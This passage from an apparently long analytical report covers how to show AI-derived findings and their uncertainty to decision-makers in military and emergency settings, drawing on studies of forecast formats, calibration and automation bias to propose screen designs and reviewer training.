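Minab shows a different weakness, since a target file that cited the official database would have had a respectable source even if the entry was out of date. The directive's attention to the age of information helps only if someone can see when the database entry was last checked, and if corrections such as the 2019 note appear alongside it.

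### Do labels slow the work or go unread?

Officers who have to act quickly may see all this as paperwork. Software can save prompts, documents and versions without taking any of their time. Checking sources does take time, so staff should begin with the claims on which the action depends. They can find these by asking which sentence, if false, would lead them to cancel the operation. In the ship report, only the sentence about the cargo met that test.

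For fixed targets, staff can do much of the checking before a crisis. If comparing a site's classification with a recent image takes five minutes, 1,000 sites take about 83 hours, or one working day for eleven people. Staff could have checked buildings on a decades-old list long before the war. Sites with unclear images would take longer, and checking in advance does not help with a moving vehicle or an emergency call, where there may be no time for a second reader. In those cases, the person who decides should at least know that nobody has checked the finding.

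The complaint that people soon ignore labels is harder to answer. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, within five months. If nearly every document carries an AI label, the label no longer helps readers tell a risky claim from a paragraph that AI only tidied. The ship case doesn't settle the matter, because public accounts don't show whether officials discovered the use of AI or the wrong cargo first. It is therefore unclear whether a label would have prompted an earlier check.

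I think the objection is right about labels that rely only on the reader's attention. An organisation should reserve the prominent mark for AI inferences that nobody has confirmed, and record routine uses only in the log. It can also make some omissions block the next step. For example, software could prevent users from forwarding a target if the latest image check is older than a set limit, or a report if its main claim has no link to a source. People under pressure will try to get round such a rule, perhaps by entering today's date without opening the image. The software should therefore take the date from the image file, and a supervisor should sometimes repeat the check.

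A label can also make readers too suspicious. An officer who discards every AI inference will lose some correct ones, perhaps including the next warning that a barracks has become a school. The label should prompt the reader to check the source.

### The ship report, rewritten

The main claim in the version that circulated was that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The version below keeps the doubts, but its cargo, dates and file numbers are invented because the real ones are not public.

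1. Main point: The purpose of the ship's cargo is unknown. An AI chatbot suggested that it is for a nuclear weapons programme, but neither source below supports this.
2. Observed: The manifest of 3 April lists 14 industrial pumps (file M-12, page 2). In a call intercepted on 5 April, a port agent mentions the pumps but no buyer or use (file S-40).
3. Inferred by AI, unconfirmed: The chatbot connected the pumps with a nuclear programme because such a programme could use them. Ordinary factories use them too.
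4. Use of AI: The chatbot made the inference in line 3 and drafted lines 2 and 3 on 6 April. Log 771 holds the question, the documents, the model version and the full answer.
5. Check: A second analyst read the manifest and the full transcript of the call on 6 April and found no mention of nuclear components.
6. Still open: The loading port has not yet identified the buyer. This report alone does not justify boarding the ship.

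## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

Plain sentences were enough to explain the uncertainty in the rewritten ship report because neither source supported the nuclear claim. More often a finding has some support, and the person who decides needs to know how much. A system can express this as a general warning, a word such as "likely", a percentage, a count, a range or a list of possible answers. In experiments, people make different decisions depending on the format, even when the evidence is the same.

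### Warnings and words

Many AI products carry a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears with every answer, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell which ones are wrong. A warning helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Words such as "likely" can vary from one answer to the next, but readers interpret them very differently. Some organisations therefore give each word a numerical range. Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, and the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, each have their own scale.

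| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A flood with a 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale and about even on the climate scale, so an official who receives reports from both kinds of expert needs to see the number as well as the word. A language model that writes "likely" may be following neither scale. Users should test how often the events it calls "likely" actually happen before they convert the word into a percentage, and do the same for its other probability words.

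Small changes in a model's phrasing can also change whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be partly chance. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be explained by chance.

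Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether such phrases help people get the right answer. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the internet, and some also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on only half of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

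| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubts | 81% | 64% |
| Impersonal doubts | 78% | 68% |
| First-person doubts | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person doubts made a statistically significant difference. People who saw them searched the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. The researchers had placed the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People did better because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random doubts would mostly cast suspicion on correct answers.

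The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. People who saw no AI answers were about as accurate as that group and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1. Expressing uncertainty can therefore reduce the harm from a poor system without making the system worth using.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This adjustment can mislead people if the internal confidence is badly calibrated. Short answers are safer in any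 case, because extra text can make a weak claim look stronger.

### Percentages, counts and advice

The most detailed evidence on showing uncertainty as numbers comes from a game about icy roads. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her student Jared LeClerc published results from it in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). LeClerc describes three experiments in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

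In the first study, 304 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and could pay $1,000 to salt the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. The students earned real money for playing well.

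One group saw only the expected temperature, such as 35°F. A second also saw a percentage ("a 20% chance"), and a third saw a count ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth saw the temperature with advice on whether to salt, which the software based on the 17% threshold. The table covers the 150 students in the analysis who began with the more accurate forecasts. The second column shows how much more each decision cost, on average, than the best possible choice.

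| Forecast | Extra cost per decision | Trust (1–5) | Did not salt at 17–23% risk | Salted at 10–16% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 51% | 30% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 | 51% | 22% |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 65% | 10% |
| With a count | $205 | 2.8 | 54% | 21% |

Students who saw a percentage or a count made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. The difference between the percentage and the count was not significant. Advice alone did not lead to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone, even though it was the best advice the software could give.

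The fourth column should worry anyone who issues warnings, because students who saw a 20% chance of freezing chose not to salt about two-thirds of the time. That chance was high enough to justify salting, but it sounded small. Students in this group who described salting above a certain probability put that threshold at about 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a percentage or count described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

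Probabilities were most valuable when the forecasts were poor. LeClerc doubled the typical forecast error and looked at days when salting was right in both conditions. As the error grew, students who saw probabilities went from salting on 64% of those days to 72%, while the others went from 63% to 58%. But among students who began with the poor forecasts, showing probabilities made no significant difference. Their trust also stayed lower after the forecasts improved. An organisation that gives reviewers an unreliable system first may be unable to undo the harm by improving the display.

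In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice, either by showing the arithmetic or by describing the advice's long-run benefit. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the average value of decisions. In the third experiment, LeClerc combined the advice with a probability in two ways, and both did better than the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that combining advice with a probability led to the best decisions and the lowest error rate.

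The third experiment can't show what the advice added, because no group saw a probability without advice. An earlier conference summary of the experiments, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), reports that advice combined with a probability was no better than the probability alone. The case for adding a probability to advice is therefore stronger than the case for the reverse.

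The players were mostly 19-year-olds who learned the result of every decision immediately, whereas a mayor may order only one evacuation in a career. The benefit doesn't seem limited to students, though. Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that numerical probabilities help a broad range of people, including those without higher education.

### Ranges and trust

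Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, and others a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

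On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 when no uncertainty was shown, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Only the sentence caused a significant drop. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. The word "estimated" alone didn't make the figure seem less certain.

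The researchers then ran a test with 1,531 participants using a live BBC News article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only "3.9%", but there was no significant difference in trust.

These experiments dealt with existing facts, and the results may differ for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. Some loss of trust may be reasonable, since a figure with a wide range deserves less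 trust than an exact one.

Readers also have trouble judging whether a range is wide. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. A forecast that a river will peak between 5.1 and 6.3 metres means little to someone who doesn't know the height of the levee. The display should mark the level at which the decision changes.

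### Several possible answers

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less sure. To build one, an engineer takes past cases with known answers and looks up the probability the model assigned to the true answer in each. Suppose there are 99 cases, and the tenth-lowest probability is 12%. In a new case, the model lists every answer it assigns a probability of at least 12%. If the new case is like the old ones, the list will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

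Suppose the naval staff's system gives a ship's cargo a 55% chance of being fertiliser, 25% pumps, 13% missile parts and 7% food. The set would contain fertiliser, pumps and missile parts. If the system gave fertiliser a 96% chance, the set would contain only fertiliser. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by how many cargoes the set lists, without reading the percentages.

The 90% is an average over all ships. If smuggling is rare, the sets could contain the true answer for 91% of ordinary cargoes but only half of the smuggled ones. One set in ten may omit the true answer, so a reviewer can't rule out an answer just because it is missing. The engineer also needs many past cases with known answers, which exist for cargoes or X-rays but rarely for a decision such as whether to board.

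For that kind of decision, a system can show several full answers side by side, so the reviewer can compare their reasons and notice an assumption that only one of them makes. Haduong (2025), in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, generated ten answers to each of a set of recipe questions and recorded which faults appeared in at least one of the ten. Some questions also had more than one correct answer. A grader who read only one answer per question would have missed much of this.

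But reading ten answers takes time. Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told weather scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track did not help him. LeClerc quotes him as saying, "We need less data and more decision-level information." One way to meet this request is to group the answers by action, then show one short example from each group and the number of answers in it.

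### When time is short

Few of these formats have been tested under real pressure. Haduong had people judge reviews under performance and time pressure, with advice from an AI system. The pressure sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but it mostly made people less likely to rely on the advice appropriately. A format that works for a calm reader may therefore work less well for a commander with another proposal waiting.

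One remedy is to spend more of the available time on the most doubtful cases. The experiment that compared 10 seconds with 25 also tested a rule that gave people more time when the AI was less confident. Domfeh and Dancy report that this rule, combined with explanations, further reduced the influence of wrong predictions and improved the combined accuracy of people and AI. However, the rule leaves people the least time to catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Reviewers should therefore have a minimum time to consider any irreversible action, however confident the AI is.

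### How forecasters turn 50 runs into a probability

Weather and flood forecasters have the longest experience of showing uncertainty to people who must act on it. They use an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly and a small error today can become a large one in five days.

Suppose a forecaster runs a river model 50 times for a town behind a six-metre levee. Each run starts with slightly different values for rainfall and soil moisture, all within the instruments' margin of error. If the water tops the levee in 12 of the 50 runs, the ensemble gives a 24% probability of that happening.

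That figure is provisional until someone checks similar forecasts against what happened. The forecaster collects, say, 200 earlier forecasts that gave a chance of about 24% and counts how often the river reached the forecast level. The forecasts were well calibrated if it did so 48 times, but if it did so 70 times, the true rate was 35% and the forecaster should raise the displayed figure. Water seldom tops any one levee, so the check has to include lower water levels and other rivers. The result is less certain for the most extreme floods.

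A second check tests whether the 50 runs differ enough. If the real peak behaves like one more run, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st by height, so it should fall outside the range of the 50 runs in only 2 of 51 cases, or about 4%. If that happens in 15% of past floods, the runs are too alike, and the forecast looks more certain than it is.

Forecasts have improved greatly alongside this habit of scoring them. According to figures LeClerc cites, the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts missed a storm's landfall point by about 350 miles on average in the mid-1980s and by about 100 miles in the early 2010s.

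AI models now produce ensembles too. In the 2025 hurricane season, the center's forecasters could consult an experimental Google DeepMind model that generates 50 possible versions of each storm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI ensemble daily that July. Forecasters can check these systems as they check older ones, because each storm's actual track is known within days. By the start of the 2026 season, they had a full season of outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

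### Twelve of 50 runs top the levee

The official responsible for the town has to decide by 6 p.m. whether to evacuate the streets behind the levee, and the format of the forecast could easily determine the decision.

If the forecaster gives only the average peak, 5.6 metres, the official will probably conclude that the levee will hold, because the average doesn't show the 12 runs in which the water tops it. On the American intelligence scale, a 24% chance is "unlikely", which sounds like a reason not to wake people. Giving the 24% figure is better, but it is still below the 31% that LeClerc's students, on average, considered high enough to act on.

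Suppose the town decided in the spring that failing to evacuate before a flood would be nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing. The official should then order an evacuation if the probability of a flood is above 10%. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the model's probability, but even the low end of the 95% range, about 13%, is above that threshold. The official should therefore order the evacuation, and more runs would be unlikely to change the decision.

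A useful message would read: "Evacuate the streets behind the levee by 18:00. There is a 24% chance that water will top it before noon tomorrow (12 of 50 runs). Our agreed limit for evacuation is 10%." This message combines advice with a probability, and the limit shows why a chance that sounds small requires action. The message also defines the event and the deadline, because "24%" alone could refer to any flooding in the county.

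Residents may still ignore the order. LeClerc recounts that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders when Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". The official should also tell residents that the levee will probably hold. The streets will stay dry in about three of four such evacuations, and people who expect this have less reason to see the next order as another false alarm.

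### Why 18 of 20 runs is not 90%

Agreement between a language model's repeated answers measures how consistent the model is, not how likely it is to be right. If 18 of 20 runs advise against boarding a ship, nobody should display this as "90% likely to be right", even though the runs look like an ensemble.

A forecaster varies the facts that nobody knows exactly between runs of a flood model. All 20 runs of the language model use the same text and differ because the software picks words at random, so a false report about the cargo would affect every run. The number of runs that recommend an action shows only how consistently the model recommends it.

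The flood forecaster also has a record of outcomes. To find out whether agreement in 18 of 20 runs means a 90% chance of being right, the naval staff would need past cases with that level of agreement in which someone later established the right decision. Estimating a rate near 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 such cases. No navy has records of that many comparable confrontations, and if a patrol holds back, the staff may never learn what boarding would have achieved. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness where it could be compared with known answers, as in Ding's tests on hard questions.

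Language models can build a track record by forecasting events with clear outcomes. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. These bots compete in tournaments, where they answer questions such as whether an event will happen by a certain date. The standard template combines forecasts from several AI models into one, and the organisers score that forecast once the answer is known. Hundreds of scored forecasts could justify displaying a bot's percentage for similar questions.

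That record would still be a weak basis for trusting its advice in a naval crisis. Dhawka and colleagues warn that results from tournament questions may not carry over to other situations, and that a model's training data may include the outcomes of the past events used to test it. If the staff test a 2026 model on a confrontation from 2023, it may repeat the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

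The screen should therefore present the number only as a count of answers: "18 of 20 AI answers advise against boarding. This is not the chance that the advice is right." LeClerc's wording, "20 out of 100 days like this", should not be used for this count because it refers to days on which the roads froze. His experiments are not evidence that people understand a count of AI answers equally well.

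### A screen for a two-minute decision

Suppose the system has finished its 20 runs, and the officer on duty has two minutes to decide about the cargo ship. Everything the officer needs to read must fit on one screen. The details below are invented.

| Line | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not board yet. Follow the ship until the loading port names the buyer. |
| All AI answers | Follow: 13 of 20. Wait for the port without following: 5. Board now: 2, because the ship reaches harbour in five hours. |
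| Chance of being right | Unknown. No comparable past cases. |
| Weakest source | Ownership record, last checked 11 months ago. |
| What would change the answer | Board if the port links the buyer to a weapons programme. Let the ship go if the port confirms a civilian factory. |

An officer reading 240 words a minute can finish this in well under half a minute. The officer then has enough time to call the port or open the ownership record, but would not have had it after reading a page of explanation.

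The second line includes the two runs that differed and the reason given in them. An average or a majority vote would have left out the five-hour deadline, which the officer needs to know even when following the recommendation. Someone still has to confirm the deadline, since the model could have invented it.

The third line will be uncomfortable to display, and a supplier may want to replace it with a confidence score. The line should stay until the organisation has checked such scores against outcomes. On the flood official's screen, the same line can read "24% chance of flooding; past forecasts like this were about right", because someone has compared those forecasts with what happened.

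For the fourth line, the staff should choose the source that would weaken the recommendation most if it were wrong. The oldest document is not always the least reliable, because a harbour map from 2019 may still be accurate while a report from this morning rests on one informant. The screen should still show the source's age, because an officer can judge "11 months" faster than "moderate reliability".

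The last line turns the remaining doubt into a question that someone can answer. It has to list facts that could arrive before the deadline and the action each would justify. A line such as "More intelligence is needed" would be true of almost any crisis and would give the officer nothing specific to ask the port.

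## Why reviewers accept wrong advice, and what training changes

Even when the screen shows every doubt about a recommendation, an officer can still approve a wrong one or reject a correct one. Four recent studies measured how people respond to AI advice that may be wrong. They give some guidance on how to train reviewers, although none tested a training course.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

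Automation bias means trusting a system over contrary evidence. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement.

Accepting a wrong answer is a sign of bias only if the reviewer could have used evidence against it. If a system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer has no way to check its answers, accepting them is reasonable, even though the reviewer will be wrong one time in 20.

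Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Either can happen because the person never looked at the contrary evidence, or because they saw it and trusted the system more. The table shows all four combinations for the ship-screening system.

| System's mistake | The officer does not look | The officer looks but defers to the system |
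|---|---|---|
| Flags an innocent ship (commission) | Orders a boarding without opening the manifest, which lists only pumps | Reads the manifest, assumes that the system knows more and orders a boarding |
| Fails to flag a guilty ship (omission) | Lets the ship pass without opening the manifest, which lists rocket fuel | Reads "rocket fuel" and assumes that the system would have raised an alert if it mattered |

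An officer who approves wrong advice without opening the manifest leaves the same approval record as one who reads it and defers to the system, but the remedies differ. The first may need more time, or a rule that requires opening the manifest. The second needs practice in judging when their own reading is better than the system's. A log of which documents each reviewer opened can help tell the two cases apart.

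Algorithm aversion can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made the opposite mistake by accepting their system's wrong identification of the plane.

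### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

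In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. It peaked near the average score of only 0.23, so the people most easily swayed were those who knew a little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about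 a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they followed wrong advice. Many had good reason to accept help, since the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. A smaller analysis gives more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

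The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show what would happen if someone learned more about AI. If people move along the curve as they learn, a one-hour introduction could make a wary beginner more likely to follow the system.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer after AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

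These percentages appear to count every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice may be larger than this gap, because only people who start with a right answer can switch away from it, and cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

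The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. I doubt that the figures support this. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these rates would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the participant already had the right answer. If so, it is a poor measure of algorithm aversion.

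It is also unclear whether training explains the cadets' advantage. The researchers did not assign people to West Point at random, and they surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to millions. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and practice scores, but neither factor significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. So the result doesn't show that general lessons about AI made the difference. Military education, the selection of cadets or a more cautious attitude could also explain it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

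The experiment measured only errors of commission. Participants could not change an answer when they received no advice, so the results don't show whether cadets are also better at noticing what a system has failed to flag.

### Cognitive surrender and the 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates a narrow task, such as arithmetic, but keeps control of the reasoning. They ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

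Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when set to give the wrong one.

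People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Many of them would have chosen the same tempting answer without it, so the 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, 485 people did similar puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each.

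| Result | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they consulted it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed right advice, if they consulted it | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but no more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed right advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time. In the experiment that Domfeh and Dancy describe, by contrast, people with 10 seconds accepted more wrong predictions than people with 25. People may have enough time to question an answer in 30 seconds but not in 10, though the tasks also differed.

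The third experiment tested a possible remedy on 450 people. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Wrong advice still lowered their scores, from 64.2% of puzzles solved without the chatbot to 45.5% when it was set to be wrong.

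Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also can't show whether the improvement lasts beyond the session. The experiment didn't record what people were thinking, so "surrender" is the researchers' interpretation of why people followed the chatbot. Professionals checking a familiar system may behave differently from people solving puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

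### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an Ohio State University study that came closer to real crisis work. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

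The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, and both the percentage and the notes. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

When the AI predictions were most accurate, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. They consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa, in routine cases they handled easily without AI. These figures describe the extremes, not the average effect of using the system.

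Adding notes to the predictions made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The accounts do not establish whether participants overlooked this contrary evidence on the screen or saw it and deferred to the AI. Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong. They attribute this to a change in how participants assessed the patients, rather than to laziness or a conscious choice to hand over the decision.

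Morey and colleagues add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake. Their own experiment is weak evidence about senior staff because only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses. It also had no comparison group without medical training, so it can't show whether the students' education partly protected them.

### Why the results differ

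The results of the cadet and nurse studies could both be true of the same people, even though the first seems to suggest that training works and the second that it doesn't. The cadet study compared trainees with the public, while the nurse study compared performance with and without AI. The cadets still followed some wrong advice, and people with no nursing education might have done even worse than the nursing students. Differences in how the studies worked could also explain part of the contrast.

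| Feature | West Point | Wharton | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|---|
| How participants could check the advice | Compare visible features with a guide | Work out the answer | Weigh vital signs and test results |
| When they saw the advice | After giving an answer | When they asked for it | Alongside the patient's data |
| Time limit | 7 or 10 seconds | None, or 30 seconds | None mentioned |
| Feedback | During practice | After each answer, for one group | None mentioned |

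Time pressure is a poor explanation for why reviewers accept wrong advice. The cadets had the least time and seldom followed wrong advice, while the Wharton participants followed it about as often with a time limit as without one. Feedback may matter, judging by the third Wharton experiment, but it can't explain why cadets did better than the public in the aircraft task, because both groups practised with the same feedback.

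The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. A cadet could compare a wing with a picture in the guide, whereas a nurse had to combine several signs that might conflict. However, being able to check an answer helps only if reviewers try to check it and know how. Many people accepted wrong answers to the Wharton puzzles, even though they could have checked those too.

The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. That order could have protected them from bad advice, but the benefit would come from the procedure, not their training. None of these comparisons varied the order, so they can't show how much it mattered.

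The studies do not settle how realism or seniority affects reviewers. The nurse study used real patients' records and found the more worrying result, but it also differed in nearly every other way, so realism may not explain the result. A wrong answer could not have killed anyone in any of the studies. Most of the cadets and nurses were still in training, so neither study can show how a colonel or a head nurse with 20 years of experience would respond.

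The problem may not fade as users get used to AI, even though people learned how far to trust search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) answers this objection by arguing that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an AI agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. People also learn how far to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong, but in crisis work, a reviewer who lets a smuggler through may never learn of the mistake.

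### Why "AI can make mistakes" changes little

None of the four studies tested the standing notice that many AI products carry. The closest evidence comes from the aircraft experiments, in which some participants learned that their adviser was "still undergoing testing". Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points among all 9,000 adults. It made almost no difference in the younger group that Kahn and colleagues compared with the cadets.

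Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In the experiment, this description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not help them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be in real work.

Even if a general warning makes people more cautious, they may reject more good advice along with the bad. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 5 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10% of the 100 at random. On average, the reviewer catches half an error and rejects 9.5 correct recommendations. If a warning doubles the rejection rate, the reviewer catches one error but rejects 19 correct recommendations. A reviewer who knows that the system confuses two cargo codes can instead check the recommendations that depend on those codes.

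### A training plan

The plan below has five elements. An organisation can treat those marked "judgement" as reasonable practice, but the studies discussed here do not establish their effect on reviewers.

| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| Practise on cases with known errors | One experiment that combined feedback with payment |
| Keep the unaided skill in use | Indirect evidence from students and doctors |
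| Learn the system's typical failures | Judgement; evidence on general AI knowledge is mixed |
| Run the same prompt several times and compare | Judgement |
| Rehearse under real time limits | Judgement |

Training should spend the most time on practice with known errors. Trainees should decide whether to accept each recommendation, then learn immediately whether they were right and which piece of evidence would have shown it. The cases should include ships that the system failed to flag, because practice on alerts alone does not reduce errors of omission. Trainees should also be allowed to answer "I can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

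Training cases need to contain errors more often than real work does. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, 40 randomly chosen cases have a 45% chance of containing no errors. Reviewers of an accurate system also get little practice at catching errors during normal work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

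But if many of the practice recommendations are wrong, trainees could learn to reject everything. Suppose 10 of 40 recommendations are wrong. One trainee rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 3 of the 30 correct ones. Another rejects all 10 wrong ones and 21 correct ones. The second trainee catches more errors but also rejects 70% of the correct advice. Trainers should therefore report how many wrong and how many correct recommendations each trainee rejects, tell trainees how often the real system errs, and finish with a set of cases at a realistic error rate. Errors deliberately hidden in live work have a different purpose, which is to test the whole review process.

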